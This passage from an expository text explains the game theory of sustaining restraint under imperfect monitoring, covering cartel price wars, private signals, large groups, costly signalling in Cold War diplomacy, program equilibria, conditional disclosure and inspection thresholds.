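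Parties can sometimes do slightly better by occasionally defecting at random. This can help when a bad signal is far more likely if both defect than if only one does, because cheating on a partner that might also be defecting is then easier to detect. In an example from *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the signal is good 90% of the time if both comply, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. The best payoff is 1 if the parties always comply except when punishing, and 1.04 if each also defects at random about 5% of the time.

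### Price wars without cheating

The best-known version of this argument comes from industrial economics. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) consider a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Members cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then limit output again.

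A firm that produces more than its share earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the firms have set the trigger price and the length of the wars correctly, the two effects balance and no firm cheats. Price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough, even though every firm can work out that the others have complied and that weak demand caused the low price.

Green and Porter argue that the firms must respond to a low price with a price war, even though none of them has cheated. If they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once a war has started, no single firm gains by staying out, since it would lose money by limiting its output while the others compete. In normal times, the firms may also choose to produce somewhat more than a monopolist would. This gives up some profit but weakens the temptation to cheat, so they can manage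 with fewer or shorter wars.

In their example, firms see prices weekly, and each week the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger. Cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. They chose these figures to resemble estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, which later became the standard test of the theory.

In this model, such price wars hold the cartel together. Economists had usually taken them as evidence that a cartel was falling apart, and some concluded that governments could leave it to do so. The model needs rather special conditions. The industry must be stable over time, and everything except each firm's own output must be public knowledge. The public information must be an imperfect guide to what firms did. Firms must also decide only how much to produce, so that they cannot single out a suspect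 and punish it alone.

### Knowing who defected

That last condition accounts for much of the waste. Joint defection punishes both parties, and what they lose goes to nobody. If the punishment were a payment from one party to the other, their combined payoff would stay the same. But such a payment doesn't work with a single good-or-bad signal, because a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both parties. A rule that made party A pay party B after every bad signal would deter A from defecting but reward B for doing so.

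Suppose instead that each party has its own public signal, which is good 90% of the time if that party held back and 60% if it defected. In a simple scheme Wolitzky describes, a party whose signal is bad pays the other 1/(p − q), here 3.33, and if it refuses, both defect forever. Defecting gains 1 but raises the chance of having to pay by 30 percentage points, which costs 1 on average, so a slightly larger payment makes restraint strictly better. False alarms are as common as before, but each party receives as much as it pays over time, so both average 2, the full value of restraint. They prefer paying to walking away if δ is at least about 0.63, slightly less than the shared signal required.

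Parties that cannot pay each other money can instead make concessions in later periods, for example by holding back for a while when the other does not have to. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that, in a very wide range of games, such concessions let sufficiently patient parties come as close as they like to full restraint. The main condition is that a defection by one party must change the statistical pattern of signals in a different way from a defection by any other party.

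The condition requires only that the signals differ, even slightly. Wolitzky points out that even almost completely uninformative signals are enough if the players are sufficiently patient (δ is high enough), because large rewards and punishments can make up for weak evidence. In the partnership game, however, patience cannot make up for being unable to tell who defected.

### Checking more often

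Whether it helps parties to check the evidence as often as possible and react at once depends on the kind of evidence.

The first kind of signal is occasional bad news, such as a leak or a suspicious accident. If, in ten years, this happens once on average when both parties comply and four times when one is defecting, then by the formula above, parties that review the evidence once a year can get an average payoff of 1.59. This rises towards 1.67 as the reviews become more frequent.

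Suppose instead that the parties see only occasional good news, such as a visible success that comes five times a year on average if both comply and once a year if one defects. Silence is then the sign of defection. In any one week, the chance of silence is 91% if both comply and 98% if one defects, so parties that punished every silent week would be punishing almost constantly. Restraint is impossible under weekly reviews, however patient the parties are. With reviews every six months, the chance of silence is 8% if both comply and 61% if one defects, and the parties can get a payoff of 1.84. A defector goes unpunished for up to six months, but that does less harm than acting on poor evidence.

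Wolitzky shows that the same failure occurs when parties watch something that fluctuates continuously, such as a market price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found in 2007 that two firms cannot collude at all through shared punishments if they see only a noisy price and can adjust their output very frequently. Each short interval contains too little information to justify a punishment, and firms that can react at any moment cannot commit to waiting.

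### When each party sees something different

In the cases so far, both parties saw the same signal, so they agreed on whether a punishment was due. Often, though, the parties see different signals, which economists call private monitoring. A firm knows its own sales but not its rival's, and an intelligence agency collects information that it does not share.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, illustrates the difficulty with a two-period example. In the first period, the parties play the running prisoner's dilemma. In the second, which represents the rest of their relationship, each chooses to be friendly or hostile. Each party gets 3 if both are friendly, 1 if both are hostile, and 0 if they choose differently. If they can see each other's actions, they can agree to hold back in the first period and be friendly in the second, but to be hostile if anyone defected. A defector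 would gain 1 in the first period and lose 2 in the second, so both comply.

Now suppose each party receives its own signal about what the other did, and each signal is 99% accurate, with independent errors. The parties follow the same agreement as before, and one of them sees a bad signal. In equilibrium, that party is certain its rival held back, so it attributes the bad signal to error. It also knows that it held back itself, so there is a 99% chance that the rival saw a good signal and is about to be friendly. Being friendly is then worth 2.97 on average and being hostile 0.01, so the party ignores the bad signal.

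The argument covers every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each party strictly prefers what it is supposed to do. If both parties are certain to hold back in the first period, neither can learn anything from its own signal about what the other saw or will do next. Each party's best choice in the second period is therefore the same whatever it has seen. Since neither responds to first-period conduct, each does better by defecting at the start, so no strict equilibrium can begin with restraint. This holds even when signals are 99.9% accurate, and fails only at exactly 100%. Similarly, in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, parties that were nearly certain of everything relevant still failed to act together.

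Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, found an exception in which there are no false alarms. Two firms see separate prices, each with a random error that cannot exceed a certain size. If one firm raises its output enough, it can push the other's price lower than any error could, and a firm that sees such a price knows that its rival cheated. If the possible error is small enough, the firms can limit output permanently, and they need no more patience than if they saw each other's output directly.

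One remedy for false alarms is for both parties to receive them together. If a bad signal usually reaches both, a party that sees one has reason to expect a hostile rival and should be hostile too. In the example, it must be at least 75% sure that its rival also saw a bad signal, since being hostile to a hostile rival pays 1 and being friendly to a friendly one pays 3.

Parties can also announce what each has privately seen. Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, showed in 1998 that such public reports can restore much of the cooperation possible when everyone sees the same thing. The reports let the parties agree on whether to punish, whereas talk was useless in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the parties need a reason to report honestly. If an accused party had to compensate its accuser, the accuser would have a reason to lie. With three or more parties, the payment can go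 to someone else, so the accuser gains nothing from a false report.

Fear of retaliation can also distort reports. Wolitzky gives the example of eBay, which used to let buyers and sellers rate each other. In 2006 and 2007, sellers were especially likely to rate a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, particularly when both ratings were negative. Cheated buyers therefore had reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay began allowing only sellers to be rated.

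Another solution makes a party's beliefs about the other's signals irrelevant. Suppose the signals are almost perfect and δ is 0.9. A cooperating party that sees its rival defect stops cooperating with a probability of 1 in 18. While defecting, it returns to cooperation with the same probability each time it sees the rival hold back. The future benefit of facing a cooperating party is worth 18, so a 1 in 18 chance of losing it exactly offsets the gain of 1 from defecting. A 1 in 18 chance of regaining it likewise offsets the loss of 1 from holding back. The rival is always indifferent between holding back and defecting, so it is willing to follow the same rule, and the two can cooperate nearly all the time. Economists call such strategies belief-free. Building on this approach, Sugaya proved in 2022 that the folk theorem holds for very general kinds of private monitoring.

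It is doubtful that anyone would behave this way. A party that sees a bad signal knows the signal is an error and has no reason to prefer punishing, yet it is supposed to punish with exactly the right probability. Wolitzky suggests that if parties' tastes varied even slightly between periods, an indifferent party would surely act on those variations rather than on an old signal it knows to be irrelevant. He adds that game theorists have not fully settled how serious this objection is.

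The probabilities also have to match δ exactly. If the rival's δ were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the future benefit would be worth 38 and the rival would show restraint regardless of what it saw, which would leave the other party free to defect. Cavounidis and colleagues study which equilibria remain if the same strategies must be optimal for every sufficiently high δ. They argue that this requirement is reasonable when nobody knows how long a relationship will last, or when each party is a firm or a country whose members differ in their patience. Restraint easily meets the requirement under perfect monitoring, but when signals are private and independent, permanent defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that does.

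This objection seems strong enough to rule out belief-free strategies as a practical basis for an agreement. Parties that watch each other privately would do better to create shared information by taking joint measurements or publishing reports.

### How far patience can replace information

The folk theorems let δ approach 1 while the quality of the signals stays fixed. Real parties have some particular degree of patience and some particular quality of information, and they need to know whether the two together are enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that holds in every equilibrium:

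gain from defecting ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

Detectability measures how much a defection changes the probabilities of the signals. For a signal that is either good or bad, it equals (p − q)²/[p(1 − p)] when both parties are holding back. With q = 0.6, this is 1 when p is 0.9, 0.25 when p is 0.8 and 0.05 when p is 0.7. The formula includes the variance of payoffs because payoffs must vary to reward or punish. For the best rule with p = 0.9, the formula gives a minimum δ of 0.6, slightly below the 0.67 that the parties actually need.

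Halving the difference between p and q cuts detectability to about a quarter, so parties must look about four times as far ahead to have the same incentive to hold back. Patience helps no more than this, even though patient parties can collect evidence over a long time before they judge each other. As the record grows longer, random variation in it grows too, and any single act becomes less likely to affect the verdict.

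The limit applies to both public and private signals. To prove it, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine that a neutral mediator receives every signal and privately advises each party on what to do, while the parties themselves see nothing. This is the best possible use of the available information, so the parties cannot achieve anything the mediator cannot. A central body that collects everyone's reports can solve the problem of parties seeing different things, but it cannot help if the signals are too weak even when combined.

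### Large groups

Adding parties does not by itself raise the patience needed to sustain restraint. In the five-party example from the first section, a lone defector gained 1 and each party lost 2 per period in a general breakdown, the same as with two parties. With these payoffs, a δ of 1/3 is enough for a group of any size if every party sees everything the others do.

The group would not need detailed information either if nobody ever made a mistake. An alarm that sounded whenever at least one party defected would be enough, because each party would know that its own defection was certain to set it off. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, use this example to show how much changes with a little noise. Suppose each party has a 1% chance per period of doing the opposite of what it intended, and everyone punishes everyone when the alarm sounds. The formulas for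 false alarms then give the following results, ignoring the small direct effect of the mistakes on payoffs.

| Number of parties | 2 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a false alarm** | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 67% |
| **Best average payoff** | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.64 | 0.25 | restraint impossible |

The group could tolerate a few apparent defections and punish only when their number passes a threshold. A single party's conduct would then matter only if the count was right at the threshold. If the threshold is close to the usual number of mistakes, the group often punishes itself, and if it is far above that number, one more defection almost never triggers punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no collective punishment avoids this problem unless the parties' patience grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

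They present the result as a formal version of a remark by the philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that failing to do his part would immediately lead to "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Punishing only the defector is far more effective than punishing everyone, but it requires information about what each party did. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much a signal can reveal about who did what and divide it by the number of parties. If this information per party is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, the parties behave almost as they would in a single encounter. A market price or the state of a fish stock carries roughly the same amount of information whether ten parties affect it or a thousand. To sustain restraint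 with such a signal, the parties' time horizon, roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods, has to grow at least in proportion to their number.

Adding parties defeats restraint when the group can observe only a total, or when it can punish only by giving up restraint altogether. A large group can succeed if it monitors and penalises members individually, and it doesn't have to check everyone every period. Suppose it checks a random 5% of members each period, and anyone it finds defecting loses 20. The expected penalty is 1, which is enough to cancel the gain from defecting in a group of any size, though the number of checks must grow with the group.

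Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines, the loss of their syrup and eventually the seizure of their farms. Fear of a price war seems to play no part in keeping members compliant. But the cartel has the government's approval, and groups of sovereign states or rival companies seldom have an authority with such powers to enforce their agreements.

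In some large groups, people interact only in pairs, like traders who meet a new partner each time. In theory, even strangers who cannot recognise each other can sustain restraint if everyone who meets a defector starts to defect too, because defection then spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that this fails if a small fraction of people follow fixed habits whatever the incentives, as some members of any large population probably do.

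In Heller and Mohlin's main model, seeing a few of a new partner's past acts helps sustain cooperation only when fear is a stronger motive than temptation, meaning that P − S is larger than T − R. People can then cooperate with partners who have clean records and defect against those with at least two known defections. If temptation is the stronger motive, the gain from defecting is largest against the partners most likely to cooperate, and cooperation breaks down. In the running example both differences equal 1, which puts it on the border between the two cases.

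## Signals of intent and promises that depend on others

Parties that have no useful record of each other's conduct can try to show their intentions in other ways. They may send a signal that a party planning to defect would lose too much by sending. They may also bind themselves in advance, sometimes on condition that others do the same.

Suppose a rival will hold back only if it trusts the other party. That party may be a complier, with the payoffs of the assurance game (T = 1, R = 2), or a would-be defector, with those of the running prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2). Without the rival's trust, both sides defect and get 0. With it, a complier gets 2 and a defector gets 3. The party could try to win that trust with a gesture that costs the same whoever makes it, such as burning money in public. But a complier would give up at most 2 for the rival's trust, while a defector would give up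 as much as 3. The rival learns nothing from the gesture, because a defector would be willing to make any gesture that a complier would.

A signal separates the two only if it costs a complier less than 2 and a defector more than 3. In general, the condition is

cost to a complier < R − P, and cost to a defector > T − P,

where each party's own payoffs apply. The signal therefore has to cost the defector more than the complier, and a large bill is no proof of good faith. An AI developer's unilateral pause would have to pass the same test. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give examples from relations between states, such as investing mainly in defensive weapons or passing up cheap opportunities to expand. These steps are expensive for a state that wants to conquer its neighbours and much less so for one that doesn't.

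### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign-Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a public threat or commitment.

A sunk cost does not change a party's later choice between restraint and defection, since the money is gone either way. It can help only by revealing what kind of party paid it. Tying hands changes the party's own payoffs. If a would-be defector arranges to lose 2 whenever it defects, restraint becomes its best choice whatever its rival does, and the rival no longer needs to know what kind of party made the arrangement. But the arrangement works only if the audience finds out about a defection, whereas a sunk cost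 requires no later monitoring.

Fearon's model concerns threats. The state that cares most about a territory gains most from being believed, so it will accept greater losses to signal its resolve than a state that only pretends to care. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that none sends a signal and then backs down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war.

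Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that a state has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but mobilisation also improves its chances in a war. In a model with both effects, bluffing is possible. Disarmament is similar, because a state that scraps its tanks loses what it paid for them and has less to gain from attacking later.

### Building trust in stages

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) solves the outbidding problem by using restraint itself as the signal. The model has two parties, each unsure whether the other is a complier or a would-be defector. They interact twice, and the first round can be about something less important than the second.

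Let t be the probability that each party gives to the other being a complier, and let the first-round payoffs be α times those of the second. Suppose that compliers hold back in the first round and defectors do not, and that compliers hold back again only if both parties did so the first time. Holding back in the first round costs a defector α whatever its rival does, because it gets 2α instead of 3α, or −α instead of 0. A complier also loses α if its rival defects, but it gains α if its rival holds back, so its average cost is α(1 − 2t). In return, a party that held back will be trusted in the second round if its rival turns out to be a complier. That prospect is worth 3t to a defector and 2t to a complier. The signal therefore works if

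α ≥ 3t and α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

If each party thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is a complier, restraint in the first round distinguishes compliers from defectors only when that round is between 0.75 and 1 times as important as the second. Below that range, defectors also hold back and wait for the larger gain in the second round, and above it even compliers will not risk holding back.

| Initial trust (t) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
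|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest stakes a complier accepts** | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| **Lowest stakes that deter a defector with T = 3, R = 2** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Lowest stakes that deter a defector with T = 2, R = 1** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Kydd concluded in a 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that such cooperation is possible "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The bottom row uses the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's presentation of his model, in which being trusted is worth 2 to both kinds of party and a suitable level of stakes exists however small t is. With the running payoffs, a defector gains more from trust than a complier does, and no first round can separate them if t is below one-sixth. Kydd stated the condition more carefully in his earlier article, where reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties will take greater risks for mutual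 cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that the right stakes occur often. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". A frightened state may find every convincing concession too dangerous, while a secure one can make only concessions that a hostile state would also make. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither has the advantage. If defence is stronger, even aggressive states buy defensive weapons, so only a very large concession would set a peaceful state apart. The model shows that suitable stakes can exist, but two governments may not have an issue of that size to negotiate. Even with suitable stakes, laboratory players built less trust than the model predicts.

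### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. Walsh (2007) recounts in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* that Kydd found little change in American opinion after the offers Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985, soon after becoming Soviet leader. These included proposals to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up little and risked little by making them. Opinion shifted after the Soviet Union accepted American terms for eliminating those missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces unilaterally and allowed anti-Communist revolutions in eastern Europe. An expansionist government would have had far more to lose from these steps. Kydd found the same trend among both liberals and conservatives such as President Reagan.

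The archival evidence is less tidy. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports from three historical cases. Reagan and his secretaries of state and defence disagreed about which Soviet actions were costly. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and the domestic reforms that Gorbachev proposed in 1988 helped persuade Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz that Soviet intentions had changed. But Reagan also repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summit meetings, which count as cheap talk in the theory. Earlier, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had transformed President Carter's view of Soviet intentions, but not that of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance.

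Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, examined nine cases of Soviet reassurance during the Cold War and judged that American officials had read Soviet intentions correctly in five. The cost of a signal did not explain which signals officials believed. Bowen argues that they looked for signs that Soviet leaders had risked their own political positions, for example by acting against the interests of the military. This fits the condition for a separating signal better than it may seem, because observers can infer little about leaders' intentions from a cost that those leaders can pass on to the population.

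A different difficulty, according to Walsh, is that a government may change its beliefs without changing its policy. The United States agreed to restructure NATO to reassure the Soviet Union but offered only small amounts of economic aid. The president and the Democratic majority in Congress agreed on restructuring NATO, but the president wanted to give less aid than Congress did and was able to block the rest.

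These critics do not refute all of Kydd's account, since Yarhi-Milo also found that the withdrawal from Afghanistan mattered. Costly concessions seem to have helped, but their effect also depended on who noticed them and what else those people believed. Observers could also have to wait to see a concession carried out. According to Yarhi-Milo, Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in December 1988, but American estimates of the military balance changed only in late 1989, after the first cuts had taken place.

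### When others see a commitment imperfectly

A party that binds itself in order to influence a rival needs the rival to see the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined what happens when the rival sees that commitment almost perfectly.

Suppose a leader with the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma moves first, and a follower with the payoffs of the assurance game moves second. A follower that sees the leader's move will copy it. The leader gets 2 by holding back and 0 by defecting, so it holds back. If the two moved at the same time, both would defect and get 0, because one tempted party is enough to make the other defect. Moving first in full view is therefore worth 2 to the leader.

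Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time. If the leader is certain to hold back, a follower that seems to see a defection knows it must be an error, and still holds back. But then the leader can defect without consequences and get 3, so it won't hold back. The only pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither party randomises, is for both to defect. The leader loses its entire advantage, even if the error rate is one in a million. Private signals caused the same problem in repeated play, where a party that is sure of its rival has no reason to act on a signal of defection.

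van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding random choices. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example above, the leader holds back 99% of the time. The follower always holds back when it seems to see restraint, and does so 66% of the time when it seems to see a defection. Because the leader occasionally does defect, an apparent defection is equally likely to be real or an error, and the follower is willing to randomise. The leader averages 1.99, almost the full value of 2.

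It is unclear whether real parties would reach this equilibrium. Schlag (2001) and a co-author tried many learning and evolutionary processes on Bagwell's game and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. But the experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the second mover pays for more or less precise information about the first.

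The problem in this example comes largely from the follower's certainty about the leader, and a little real doubt removes it. Suppose that 5% of leaders always defect. An apparent defection is then about 84% likely to be real, so the follower defects in response. The other leaders get 1.97 by holding back and 0.03 by defecting, so they hold back without randomising. Bagwell's result is therefore a warning about commitments that everyone takes for granted, because nobody has a reason to act on evidence that one has failed.

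### Dispositions that others can partly read

Parties may also know something about each other's character. The philosopher David Gauthier based a defence of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most in each situation, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser, or conditional cooperator, holds back if it expects the other party to do the same, and otherwise defects.

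If everyone could see each other's dispositions, conditional cooperators would show restraint towards each other and nobody could exploit them. But a straightforward maximiser would do at least as well as a conditional cooperator in every encounter if dispositions were completely hidden. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

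Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in a population whose members meet at random. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and both hold back. Let q be the chance that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, which recognises it and exploits it. In every other encounter both parties defect and get 0. With the running payoffs, a conditional cooperator gets 2rp from successful cooperation and loses (1 − r)q to exploiters, while a straightforward maximiser gets 3rq. The first does better if 2rp − (1 − r)q > 3rq, which means

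p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

For any prisoner's dilemma, the right-hand side is (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × [(P − S)/(R − P)].

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when the ratio of successful recognition (p) to being fooled (q) exceeds 2. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the ratio is 2.67, and conditional cooperators average 0.65 against 0.45 for straightforward maximisers. If exploiters get better at hiding and q rises to 0.5, the ratio drops to 1.6, and conditional cooperators average 0.55 against 0.75 for straightforward maximisers.

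| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratio p/q must exceed** | 1.56 | 2 | 6 | 51 |

When conditional cooperators are a small minority, they need to be very good at recognising one another, because they seldom meet and exploiters are common. Conditional cooperation is much easier to maintain than to introduce.

An obvious objection is that a party can gain even more by faking the disposition. A straightforward maximiser gains 3 by passing for a conditional cooperator, while a real one gains only 2 when another recognises it, so impostors will put more effort into imitation than honest parties will put into proving their disposition. If impostors became indistinguishable from real conditional cooperators, q would equal p and the ratio would be 1, which is too low for any value of r because the threshold is never below 1.5. Gauthier thought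 that conditional cooperators would have reason to get better at detecting others' dispositions. That may keep the ratio high enough among people who have known each other for years, but nothing in the argument ensures that detection will keep ahead of imitation.

Critics also ask why a party would act on the disposition when the time comes, since two conditional cooperators that recognise each other can each still gain 1 by defecting. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. To anyone who judges each act separately, the disposition looks like another promise with nothing to enforce it.

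### Agreements that take effect only if everyone joins

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival can exploit an unconditional promise to hold back. A party may therefore prefer a conditional commitment, a binding promise to hold back if and only if specified others do.

*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) studies a simple version. Two players decide whether to join an agreement to hold back before they play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and they then share a fee for running it. A player doesn't have to fear being the only one to sign, because they can join, hold back if the agreement forms and defect if it doesn't.

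Parties that join an agreement are still tempted to cheat once it is in force, so with the payoffs in the running example, the agreement still needs a reward or penalty above 1. Han finds that if the institution has enough money, rewarding compliance produces more cooperation than punishing violations. Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining can increase cooperation further, because the agreement can be enforced only if parties join it.

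### Promises written as programs

A commitment that carried itself out would not need rewards or penalties. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how this could work in what he called a program equilibrium. Each party submits a computer program that chooses its move, and each program receives the other's text as input. For example, a party could submit the program "If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back; otherwise, defect."

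If both parties submit this program, the texts match, both programs hold back, and each party gets 2. If one party switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other party's program defects and the party that switched gets at most 0. Neither party can gain by switching, so restraint is an equilibrium for two self-interested parties even when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Both parties submitting a program that always defects is also an equilibrium, so the method makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

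Promises that depend on what the other party does can be circular. If two parties each promise to hold back if the other does, then both holding back and both defecting are consistent with their promises. If one promises to copy the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises. Programs can avoid this circularity by comparing their texts, because a program that reads the other's text can reach a decision without first working out what the other will do.

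A program that holds back only against exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a single space, even if both have the same purpose. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program. With a small probability, say 5%, it holds back without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that is sure to end, after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain holds back, and the others all copy it. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 0.15 against Oesterheld's program.

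In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result, the commitment folk theorem. Each party in a two-party game chooses a commitment device, a rule that picks its move according to which device the other has chosen. With suitable devices, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The ordinary folk theorem gives a similar result for patient parties that meet repeatedly, but with commitment devices a single encounter is enough. Either party may decline to use a device and play the original game.

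### Disclosing secrets on condition

Parties often need to know more about each other than their promises. A state that privately knows its army is strong may refuse a settlement and go to war because its opponent does not believe the army is strong. If the state can prove its strength, it usually has a reason to do so. The strongest states would reveal their strength first, then the next strongest, until silence became a sign of weakness. Economists call this unravelling.

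*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country that offers to divide a territory with another, whose army may be strong or weak. The first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, so it makes an offer that a strong country would reject. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the weak point, but it would not risk attacking on a guess. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

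The second country can avoid this problem through conditional disclosure, using a device that admits the inspectors only if the first country's device is already committed to an acceptable division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that leaves each party, given what it privately knows, at least as well off as under the worst punishment the others could impose. If a party submits the wrong device, the others share their secrets with one another to punish it, but reveal nothing to that party. In earlier theories without such disclosure, an agreement also had to give every party a reason to report its secrets honestly, which can rule out all fully efficient outcomes.

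All three results rest on strong assumptions about what parties can see and what binds them.

| | What each party can read | What binds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz** | The full text of the other's program | The program makes the move and its owner cannot step in |
| **Kalai and colleagues** | Which device the other has chosen | The device makes the move, though a party may choose not to use one |
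| **DiGiovanni and Clifton** | The others' devices, and any secrets they disclose, which they cannot falsify | The device controls both the move and the disclosure |

If a party could replace its program after others had read it, the parties would be back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Reading a program is useless without proof that the same program will make the decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their model as an upper limit on what agents with extreme transparency and credible commitment could achieve, and say that current systems lack these abilities. Governments and companies are even harder to read than programs, and later leaders can change their decisions.

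A binding device avoids Bagwell's problem. Suppose each of Tennenholtz's programs makes a mistake in 1% of its comparisons. Two parties that submit matching programs still average 1.98, and one that submits a program that always defects gets 0.03. Bagwell's follower ignored an apparent defection because it was free to conclude that the evidence was wrong, whereas a program follows the instructions it was given and acts on the evidence.

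### Incompatible commitments

The folk theorems allow unequal bargains as well as equal ones, so parties can fail by committing to incompatible bargains. Suppose party A's device will cooperate only if B always holds back while A does so half the time. That bargain gives A 2.5 and B 0.5 on average, and B would do better to accept it than to get 0. But B may have submitted a device that requires the same bargain with the roles reversed. Each party's threat is reasonable, but neither device's condition is met, so both defect, which is the outcome the devices were meant to prevent.

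In one model, each party can either demand the larger share or use a flexible device. A party using the device accepts the other's demand if there is one, and otherwise holds back on equal terms.

| | Rival is flexible | Rival demands more |
|---|---|---|
| **Party is flexible** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Party demands more** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken. A party should demand more if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be flexible. In the equilibrium that treats both parties alike, each demands more half the time. A quarter of encounters then end in joint defection, and the average payoff is 1.25, compared with 2 if both were flexible. If one party can commit first and prove it, the other will give way, but this gives both a reason to rush to commit before they know what the other wants.

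## When inspection and verification change incentives

Governments and companies can rarely use a mechanism that forces them to keep an agreement. Because they usually remain free to cheat, the agreement has to make restraint more beneficial than cheating, and inspection can help do that.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose a party knows that its rival is holding back. It gets R if it does the same. If it secretly defects, an inspector discovers this with probability d, and the party then gets F instead of T. Defecting therefore brings (1 − d)T + dF on average, and restraint is at least as good if

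d ≥ (T − R)/(T − F).

In the running example, with T = 3 and R = 2, the threshold depends on what happens after detection.

| What follows detection | F | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rival defects too and adds a penalty | −3 | 1/6 |
| The rival defects too | 0 | 1/3 |
| The party suffers a mild sanction | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| The party goes back to complying and loses nothing else | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 3 | No amount is enough |

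The last row illustrates Iklé's point that detection without consequences deters nobody. F also includes what the party gained before the response, so a slow response raises the threshold, as a mild one does. The threshold depends on T too, which outsiders can only estimate. If T is actually 5, a rival that responds by defecting must detect 60% of violations to deter them, not 33%.

Iklé considered four consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. In the running example, restoration lowers F to 0, but only if it comes in time. A threshold of 1/6 requires harsher measures.

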